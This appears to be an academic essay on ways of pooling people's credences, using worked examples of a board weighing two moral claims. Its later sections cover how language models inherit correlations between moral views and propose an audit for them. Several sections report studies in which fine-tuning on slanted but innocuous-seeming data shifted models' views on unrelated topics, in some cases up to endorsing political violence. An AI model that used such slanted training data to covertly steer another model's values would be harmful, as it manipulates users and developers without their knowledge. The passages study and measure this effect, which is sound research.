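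According to Pennock and Wellman, a group that uses linear pooling usually can't keep a graph on which all its members agree, because the pool generally links every question to every other, even if the members see few links. Even if everyone has the same graph, finding a single conditional credence in the linear pool is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of questions grows. The group can avoid some of this work by keeping the members' graphs separate and averaging their answers to each query.

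Geometric pooling keeps the graph if the arrows run from I to A and from I to B. Each member's credence in a complete set of answers is then the product of a factor that depends on A and I and a factor that depends on B and I. Geometric pooling raises these products to powers, multiplies them together and rescales the result, which gives a product of the same form. A and B therefore remain independent once we know whether I is true.

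The result changes if the arrows run from A and B to a third claim, C. Ines and Tom's disagreement about future animals had this structure, because they both thought that C could be true only if A and B were both true. One factor now depends on all three claims. A and B are independent only after we add up the credences in C and not-C, and geometric pooling doesn't preserve those sums.

Pennock and Wellman prove that the impossibility for named questions depends only on independences that at least one member would give up after learning the answer to another question. They also show that if everyone agrees that a question is unrelated to some of the others once the answers to all the rest are known, geometric pooling preserves that independence. A graph whose lines have no arrows can represent independences of this kind, so geometric pooling preserves such a graph if all members share it.

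If members draw different graphs of plain lines, the group's graph must include every line that anyone draws. Geometric pooling can therefore connect two questions that everyone would consider unrelated whatever else they learned. Pennock and Wellman miss this when they say that their result also preserves the independence of such pairs. Suppose one person thinks that claim I bears only on B and another thinks that it bears only on A. Each has credence 0.5 in all three claims, and 0.9 that the two claims they consider linked are both true or both false. Neither sees any connection between A and B, and learning about I wouldn't create one. But the geometric pool connects both claims to I, so the pooled credence in B given A is 0.625. Linear pooling would leave it at 0.5, because both people have the same credence in A.

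To combine graphs with arrows, the group must first add a line between any two claims that point to the same third claim, then drop the arrows. After combining the graphs, it may have to add more lines before it can put the arrows back. Pennock and Wellman warn that the resulting graph can take exponentially more numbers to describe than the originals, although it may still take far fewer than a full list of states.

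If a group instead averages the numbers attached to each arrow, the result depends on the direction of the arrows, as Pennock and Wellman show. In their example, the first person has credence 0.2 in one claim, and credence in a second claim of 0.4 if the first is true and 0.6 if it is false. The second person's corresponding figures are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.45, so the averaged credence that both claims are true is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If both people describe the same credences with the arrow reversed, averaging gives 0.333.

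It has been proved that no pooling rule can, all at once, work on each table of conditional credences separately, depend only on the members' joint credences, respect complete agreement and avoid a dictator. A group can give up the requirement that the rule depend only on joint credences by choosing the graph and its arrows before anyone reports a number. Averaging table by table then keeps every independence shown in the graph. For Vera and Hugo, who would draw no arrow between A and B, this is the same as averaging their credences on each question and multiplying the averages.

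### Keeping more than one set of credences

The board could also represent its opinion by both Vera's and Hugo's sets of credences, without choosing between them. Its credence in A is then 0.3 or 0.9, and its credence in both claims is 0.06 or 0.72. A and B are independent in each set, so the board keeps Vera and Hugo's agreement that the claims are independent. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler recommend sets of credences for peers partly because no standard Bayesian method preserves the peers' shared judgments of irrelevance. Of the strategies Elkin and Pettigrew examine, only this one meets all their criteria.

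Some philosophers prefer to add to the set every weighted average of its members, so that it includes every possible compromise. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this idea to Isaac Levi. But the averages reintroduce the correlation. If Vera's weight is *w*, the covariance between A and B is 0.36*w*(1 − *w*), which is zero only if *w* is 0 or 1. A and B are therefore independent only under Vera's and Hugo's original credences.

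This is easy to overlook because both sets give the same highest and lowest credence in every claim, but the difference affects some decisions. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 100 if B is true. Vera would fund it and Hugo would not, and neither would pay to find out about A first. With equal weights, the average credence is 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, but the credence in B rises to 0.65 if A is true. Investigating A is then worth 0.6 × (65 − 60) = 3. So the filled-in set includes opinions that would justify paying for research that both members consider useless for this decision.

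Neither kind of set settles every choice. The project that pays 100 if A and B are both true and costs 30 has an expected gain of 42 on Vera's credences and an expected loss of 24 on Hugo's, so the board needs a further rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. Elkin and Pettigrew also note that sets of credences give extreme opinions too much influence, because one person reporting a credence near 0 or 1 is enough to extend the range that far.

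Sets also make it impossible to learn whom to trust. If Leila represented her opinion about the coin with the set of Mira's and Jonas's credences, her credences for the next toss would still be 0.9 and 0.1 after a hundred heads in a row.

If the board thinks it might be right to trust Vera about A and Hugo about B, or the reverse, it can include those two combinations in the average. The four possible credences in "A and B" are then 0.72, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.06. Their average is 0.30, the same as the board would get by averaging the credences on each question and multiplying the two averages.

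### Updating people before averaging

A simpler remedy is to keep linear pooling but change the order of the steps. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, considers a group whose members have all seen the same new evidence. They can update their own credences and then pool them, or pool first and then update the group's credences. If both orders always give the same result, the pooling method is externally Bayesian. Elkin and Pettigrew explain why a group might care about the order. Suppose a company is liable for an injury if its board's credence that the product would cause harm was above some threshold. If the two orders give different credences, the choice between them could determine whether the company is liable.

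With linear pooling, it does matter whether people pool their credences before or after learning something. If Vera and Hugo pool first and then learn A, their pooled credence in B rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If they learn A first, Vera's credence in B is still 0.8 and Hugo's is still 0.2, so the average stays at 0.5. The board can therefore keep each member's credences on file, update them separately and average them again with the same weights.

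The table shows what happens if everyone accepts an argument that multiplies the odds on A by nine and has no direct bearing on B.

| Procedure | A, updating first | A, pooling first | B, updating first | B, pooling first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.891 | 0.931 | 0.5 | 0.624 |
| Averaging each question, then multiplying | 0.891 | 0.931 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
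| Multiplying odds | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only geometric pooling gives the same results whether people update before or after pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew say that multiplying odds is externally Bayesian too, which is true for evidence that rules out some states without changing the odds among the rest. But an argument that only shifts the odds counts twice if Vera and Hugo both update on it before the group multiplies. Sets of credences also give the same results in either order under ordinary conditioning, and Stewart and Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, explore whether this holds for other ways of updating.

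Updating first doesn't help with a decision the board must make now, because the average credence in "A and B" is still 0.39. The fixed weights also prevent the board from giving Vera any credit for being right about A, which is a mistake if *s* is well above zero.

The board must also be careful about bets that depend on what it later learns. Before anyone learns about A, its average credences imply a price of 0.65 for a ticket on B that is refunded if A is false. If the board learns that A is true, it will value the same ticket at 0.50. A bookmaker can sell the board this ticket for 0.65 and, for 0.09, a second ticket that pays 0.15 if A is true. If A is true, the board sells the first ticket back at a loss of 0.15 and collects 0.15 on the second. If A is false, it gets a refund on the first ticket and nothing for the second. Either way, it loses the 0.09 it paid for the second ticket.

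### Asking about a suspected principle

If the board suspects that impartiality links A and B, it can add I to its list of questions. Each member reports a credence in I, and credences in A and in B on the supposition that I is true and that it is false. The board averages these numbers one by one. Let *m* be the average credence in I. If the truth of I raises the average credence in A by *a* and in B by *b*, and nothing else connects the two claims, their covariance is

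*m*(1 − *m*)*ab*.

Vera's and Hugo's original credences are compatible with very different answers. Suppose they both have a credence of 1 in A if I is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a credence of 0.9 in B if I is true and 0.1 if it is false. Vera's credence in I is 0.875 and Hugo's is 0.125. These values reproduce all four of their credences in A and B. With a pooled credence of 0.5 in I, the covariance between A and B is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the pooled credence that both claims are true is 0.46, higher than linear pooling gives.

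Suppose instead that each person has credence 0.5 in I and thinks its truth would raise the credence in each claim by only 0.2. Most of their disagreement has other causes. The covariance is then 0.01, and the credence that both claims are true is 0.31.

In both cases, Vera and Hugo should stop treating A and B as independent, because they have found a link they had overlooked. The size of the correlation depends on how strongly the principle supports each claim.

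If the members can list the premises behind each claim, the board can use Tammet and colleagues' formula for arguments with shared premises. Suppose A is true only if both I and a second premise are true, B is true only if both I and a third premise are true, and the three premises are independent. The credence in "A and B" is then the product of the credences in A and in B, divided by the credence in I so the shared premise counts only once. With credences of 0.6 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.8 in I, this gives 0.375. For three or more claims, the board has to keep the lists of premises, because knowing the overlap between each pair isn't enough.

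### Which procedure suits which use

| Use | Procedure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what a group thinks | Report everyone's joint credences, or the linear pool with its correlation | Readers may take a fact about the members for a link between the claims |
| Making one decision that depends on a few questions everyone considers unrelated | Average each question, then multiply | The result may contradict the members' agreement about a compound claim |
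| Combining opinions based on the same evidence, with more evidence to come | Geometric pooling, over states fixed in advance | Splitting one answer into versions can change the result, and a single zero rules out a state |
| Combining opinions based on separate evidence | Multiply odds and correct for the shared starting credence | Shared evidence counts more than once |
| Handling many questions with agreed links | Geometric pooling for a shared graph without arrows, or averaging table by table for a graph with arrows fixed in advance | A different graph can give different credences |
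| Deciding which of several people to trust | Linear pooling, with the between-person covariance multiplied by *s* | The estimate of *s* may be wrong |
| Avoiding any choice to which a member would object | Keep everyone's credences as a set, without the averages | The set may not favor any option |
| Answering one question at a time as arguments arrive | Update each person, then average with fixed weights | The group can't learn whom to trust or safely make conditional promises |
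| Checking a suspected common principle | Add it as a question | The members may misjudge how much it influences them |

A board should choose its procedure before it sees the results, because someone who already wants to fund or reject a project could otherwise find a respectable procedure that supports that decision. Suppose a project costs 35 and is worth 100 if A and B are both true. With Vera and Hugo's credences, the project has an expected gain of 4 under linear pooling and 4.7 if the board multiplies odds. It has an expected loss of 1.9 under geometric pooling and 5 if the board averages the credences for each question and multiplies the averages.

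## Checking language models for correlations inherited from many authors

A language model can link two moral claims even if nobody collected or averaged any credences. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes each author of that text as an agent with their own probabilities for what comes next, which the model learns to approximate. A passage seldom identifies its author, so a good predictor has to infer the kind of author from the words so far. A moral view stated in the passage is evidence about the kind of author who wrote it, and therefore about that author's other views.

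### How prediction links the claims

Suppose authors like Ruth write half of the text and authors like Carl write the other half. Each passage takes a position on A and then on B. Authors like Ruth support each claim 90% of the time and authors like Carl 10% of the time, and an author's position on A doesn't affect their position on B. If a passage supports A, the best prediction is that it will support B with probability 0.82, as in the lottery that picks Ruth or Carl by a coin toss.

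Pretraining pushes a model toward this prediction because it minimizes log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In base 2, a predictor that always gives B a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per passage on that question. Inferring the author from the position on A reduces the average loss to 0.68 bits, and giving the predictor the author's identity would reduce it to 0.47 bits.

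Lee and colleagues prove that the linear pool of a set of authors always has the lowest average log-loss. For whole passages, that is Ruth and Carl's pool. The weights on the two authors' next-word probabilities have to change as the passage goes on. A model that kept these weights fixed would stay at 0.5 on B, but it would predict less well.

Unlike a panel, a language model pools authors' views in proportion to how much each author writes, so the weights don't reflect how many people hold a view or how reliable those people are. If authors like Carl wrote three-quarters of the text, support for A would raise the model's prediction for B from 0.3 to 0.7.

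The model also learns from what people write, which can overstate their confidence. An author who is 90% sure of a claim may argue for it every time. If everyone did this, an author who supported A would be certain to support B. This would exaggerate the correlation, as does treating "yes" in a survey as a credence of 1.

Finally, the position on A is only one of many clues about the author. Vocabulary or the kind of website may identify the author before any moral claim appears. If the opening of a passage makes it certain that the author is like Ruth, the prediction for B is 0.9 whatever the passage says about A, so the link between A and B disappears.

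### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Because the aim is no longer to predict a random author, the answers may no longer match any average of what people wrote. Two studies have titles that summarize their findings: *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) and *The Limits of Simulated Societies: How Post-Training and Survey Fine-Tuning Erase Cross-Cultural Variance* (2026). In the second study, the answers to one survey question had lost their spread. Asking GPT-4o to state the distribution of people's answers, and then sampling from it, restored the spread but lowered accuracy by 12 points.

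A model that always gives the same answer about A and the same answer about B shows no correlation between them, but changing one answer may still change the other. Lee and colleagues note that developers often penalize later training for moving a model too far from its earlier version. With the usual form of this penalty, the optimal result is to multiply each possible response's earlier probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescale.

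Suppose a training conversation asks about both claims, and the reward multiplies the odds of "yes" on A by nine but doesn't depend on the answer to B. If the model starts from Ruth and Carl's pool, its probability of saying "yes" to B rises to 0.756, as the board's credence did after an argument about A. Also rewarding the answer to B would change how often the model says "yes" to it, but Yule's Q would still be 0.91 as long as the two rewards were separate.

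But if each question had its own conversation, the same calculation would leave B at 0.5. A reward for answers about A gives no reason to change answers in a conversation that never mentions A. If those answers change anyway, the cause must be how the model stores what it has learned. For example, a single internal feature might affect its answers on both subjects.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling inside a model

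Lee and colleagues mostly analyze logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling. A language model computes a score for each possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. If several components each contribute to the scores, adding their contributions is the same as pooling their probabilities geometrically. The network's last step therefore resembles a geometric pool of its own components, while pretraining favors the linear pool of the authors. Both can be true because the components need not correspond to authors.

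Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is the geometric pool of any number of different distributions. The form of the last step therefore can't show whose opinions a model combines.

They also ask when every component benefits from joining a pool. They measure a component's welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gives to an outcome, and compare its expected welfare under the pool's probabilities with that under its own. Writing H for uncertainty (entropy) and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, component i gains

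H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P, Pᵢ).

A linear pool is at least as uncertain as its members are on average, so their weighted average gain can't be positive. No linear pool can therefore make some members better off without making others worse off. Geometric pooling can't do this either with two members and two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes it can make every member better off.

By this measure, neither pool is better for Ruth and Carl. Each person's expected welfare falls from −0.94 bits to −3.47 bits under both the linear and the geometric pool, even though only the geometric pool keeps A and B independent.

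Another theorem is that if training gives more weight to one component but keeps the model's overall behavior almost the same, it must also either give more weight to components that oppose the first or take weight from ones that agree with it. All these results are about probability distributions, and Lee and colleagues don't test them on a trained model. They say that a component in the theory need not match any persona or circuit that a researcher could find. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models link moral questions.

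### Training on one subject changes answers on others

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) describes an early test of its effects, using about 6,000 requests for opinions on six social and political topics, with each request paired with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. After fine-tuning on slanted answers about one topic, both GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama-2-7B showed the same slant on unrelated topics. GPT-3.5, the more capable model, was easier to influence.

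Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers that were factually defensible and passed moderation filters. The model's views shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. The effect also appeared in Gemma-3, and it persisted when the researchers mixed in generic data. The model's score on a mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

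We would expect roughly this if economic opinions are clues to an author's politics. Graham and colleagues also put some of the examples in the prompt without training on them, which is closer to the case of Ruth and Carl. The prompt moved the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. After fine-tuning, the answers went as far as endorsing political violence and links between race and IQ. Perhaps training makes the model imitate mainly the most extreme authors who would have written such answers, but the results don't establish this.

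Another experiment is a reason for caution about such explanations. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained to support coastal teams and the other southern ones. The models answered nine preregistered political questions on a scale from 0 to 9. For eight of the nine questions, the original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number. The retrained models spread their probability more widely, and some of their answers were far from the original model's.

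The researchers found no clear reason for the direction of these changes, which should have been easy to explain if the models had inferred a typical fan's politics. Some of the apparent political link may therefore come from the model's answers becoming more variable in general, and any test needs a control to detect this.

### Simulated respondents are often too consistent

Researchers also use language models to imitate survey respondents, so they can directly compare the correlations between the models' answers with those between people's. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and had them answer the questions those people had answered. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B on three surveys and GPT-6.1-Sol on one.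 The models' answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's.

For the two open models, Bang and colleagues drew each simulated person's answers separately, so one answer could not influence the next. All the correlation therefore came from differences between the simulated people, as it does with Ruth and Carl. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, and its answers were the most correlated, perhaps partly because earlier answers influenced later ones.

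Correcting a model's average answers doesn't remove the excess correlations. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the models' answers to one survey to match the public's overall answer to each question, answers on unrelated subjects were still 1.54 times as correlated for Qwen as for people, and 2.43 times for Gemma. They then also matched the results within each party and tried common ways of adding variety, such as more random sampling and invented life stories. For Qwen, some of these brought the correlations down to the human level or below, but mostly by making the answers random. Simulated respondents who were asked twice switched sides on an issue in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real respondents asked again after ten days.

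Giving the simulated people stable individual differences worked better. Bang and colleagues specified how far each one departed from their party on each subject, how closely they followed politics, and which values mattered to them. On the same survey, Qwen's correlations between unrelated subjects were then 1.10 times the human level, and its answers were about as stable as people's.

The same survey gives a rough estimate of how much of the correlation party alone explains. When the researchers drew answers at random from each party's published results, without a language model, the answers on unrelated subjects were about half as correlated as real people's answers.

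Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, studied questions closer to A and B. They used seven models to imitate 277 professional philosophers, based on details such as where each had studied and what they specialized in. Philosophers' answers to a typical question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' did. In GPT-5.1's answers, specializing in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with a biological view of personal identity. Among the 1,785 philosophers in the full survey, no specialty or background correlated with any view at more than 0.29. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points.

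Across pairs of questions, the correlations in the models' answers matched those in the philosophers' answers at only 0.04 to 0.16. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because 81% of the human answers were missing. If the philosophers had skipped questions at random, only about ten of them would have answered both questions in a typical pair, and correlations based on ten people are very noisy.

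Shi and Haupt also fine-tuned one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers taken from the philosophers' real positions. Fine-tuning brought the overall size of its correlations closer to people's, but the model then gave every philosopher the same answer on 15 questions.

Several other studies show that accurate averages are no guarantee of accurate correlations.

| Study | What the models received | Result |
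|---|---|---|
| *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) | Profiles of physicists and philosophers of science | Average agreement with 30 statements within 8% to 9% of people's |
| *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) | World Values Survey questions | High average agreement with people, but different correlations between answers |
| Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* | A group label, or fine-tuning on the group's posts on Reddit | Fine-tuning matched averages better, but the match with human correlations was 0.090, against 0.158 for labels |
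| Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* | Survey respondents' backgrounds, attitudes, behavior and social networks | Too strong a link between believing misinformation and sharing it |
| *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) | Real people's answers to other questions | A match of 0.70 to 0.73 with human correlations, better on direction than on size |

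The last result is much better than the others, probably because the models had each person's own answers to work from. Williams and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-3, only labels such as "German" or "conservative", and compared the average answers of ten groups. Models seem to rely on stereotypes when they have little information about a person. That fits the account of a predictor inferring an author from a few clues. But an ideal predictor would infer links of the right size, and these models often don't.

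### Simulating people and holding a view

A model that simulates a population should reproduce its correlations, including those that come from politics. If people who support legal abortion usually support strict gun control, a simulation that omits this correlation is wrong. For such a model, the results above show errors in the size and pattern of the correlations, and a correlation of zero could be as bad as one that is too large.

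When a model gives its own moral view, an argument about abortion should change its credence in strict gun control only if the correlation between the two questions isn't spurious. If it is spurious, the model can still predict that someone who accepts claim A will probably accept claim B, while keeping its own credence in B at 0.5 after being given a good argument for A.

The developers' published documents don't resolve this. In its constitution, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty about ethics but doesn't propose averaging anyone's credences, and calibration on each question separately wouldn't determine the correlations between questions.

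OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" and says that more people should be able to help shape AI. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is a rule for combining people's moral credences. Faithfulness, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, counts against using a pooled view to advise one person. A user who accepts A and doubts B should get advice based on those views, even if most people who accept A also accept B.

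A model could therefore have something like a pooled stance without its developer having chosen one. Reading the documents can't show whether it does.

### An audit

A simple experiment could check whether a language model has inherited a correlation between two moral claims, A and B, from the many authors of its training text. The auditor measures the model's credence in B, supplies an argument for A that doesn't mention B, and measures the credence in B again. People remember their first answer and may try to be consistent with it, but the auditor can prevent this in a model by starting a new conversation for each measurement. The conversations fall into several groups, all of which end with the same questions about A and B, in random order.

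- **Argument for A.** The model reads an argument that bears only on A, for example that animals feel pain as intensely as humans do.
- **Argument against A.** This should move B in the opposite direction if the model links the claims.
- **Neutral text.** The model reads a passage of the same length and style about something unrelated, such as the history of bridges.
- **A bare opinion.** The user says that they accept A but gives no reason.
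- **A known author.** The model reads the argument for A after a detailed description of its author, including the author's view on B.

The auditor then divides the change in B by the change in A, both measured against the neutral text. Suppose the model's credences are 0.50 in A and 0.51 in B after the neutral text, and 0.75 in A and 0.59 in B after the argument. The ratio is 0.08 / 0.25 = 0.32. With Ruth and Carl's credences, a linear pool would give a ratio of 0.64 and independence would give zero. The model's ratio matches that of an outsider who sets *s* at 0.5.

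The auditor needs many different arguments and wordings, because repeating one prompt would measure only the randomness in the model's answers to that prompt. If credences in B vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 250 conversations in each group.

The audit should include a pair of claims probably linked by politics, such as claims about abortion and gun control; a pair that may share a principle, such as claims about eating meat and giving to charity; and a pair on which people's views are uncorrelated. It could also repeat the political pairs in other languages and national settings. If a link changes direction from one country to another, as some correlations between people's views do, it probably comes from local authors, whereas a link based on reasons should stay the same.

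For comparison, a random half of a group of people would read the same argument for A and the other half would read the neutral text. Bang and colleagues made a similar comparison with an experiment in which people read news stories about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then rated government spending in five areas. The stories moved people's ratings of the related area by only 0.10 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's simulated respondents and 0.45 for Gemma's. Qwen still reproduced the pattern of effects across all five areas well, with a correlation of 0.85. Checking only which answers moved would therefore miss how much larger the simulated effects were.

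If the auditor tests many pairs at once, they can use two benchmarks from the study by Williams and colleagues. Shuffling people's answers shows how well a model would match their correlations by chance, which was about zero in that study. Splitting the human sample in half shows the best match that could be expected, which was about 0.999.

Each conversation should also come in two versions. In one, the model gives its own credence in B, and in the other, it predicts what the writer of the text thinks about B.

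| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A doesn't change | The argument failed, so the test says nothing about the link |
| B changes as much after the neutral text | The answers are unstable, or any long text affects them |
| B changes only when the model predicts the writer's view | The model uses the correlation to simulate people but not in its own stance |
| The model's own credence in B changes as much after a bare opinion as after an argument | The model is inferring an author or agreeing with the user, and isn't responding to reasons |
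| The effect disappears when the model already knows the author's view on B | The link comes from guessing who is speaking |
| The effect remains with a known author, in every language, and only for arguments that rest on a shared principle | The model probably sees a real connection, which people can then assess |
| B changes about as much as it does in people | The model may have inherited people's link, but that doesn't justify it |
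| B changes much more than it does in people | Training has exaggerated the link, or the model responds too strongly to arguments in general |

The change in A helps separate the two explanations in the last row. If the model's credences in A and B both move three times as far as people's, the model is too easily persuaded but doesn't link the claims more strongly than people do.

An unchanged credence in B is a good result only when the question is about the model's own stance. If the question is about the writer's views, it would mean that the model had failed to learn something true about people. When the credence does change, the model's explanation is not reliable evidence of the cause, since the model could produce a plausible principle after the fact. A better check is to remove that principle from the argument and run the test again.

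A developer would need to repeat the audit with every release, because a result for one model may not hold for the next. The newest of the three Llama releases in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* did worst on two of three measures.
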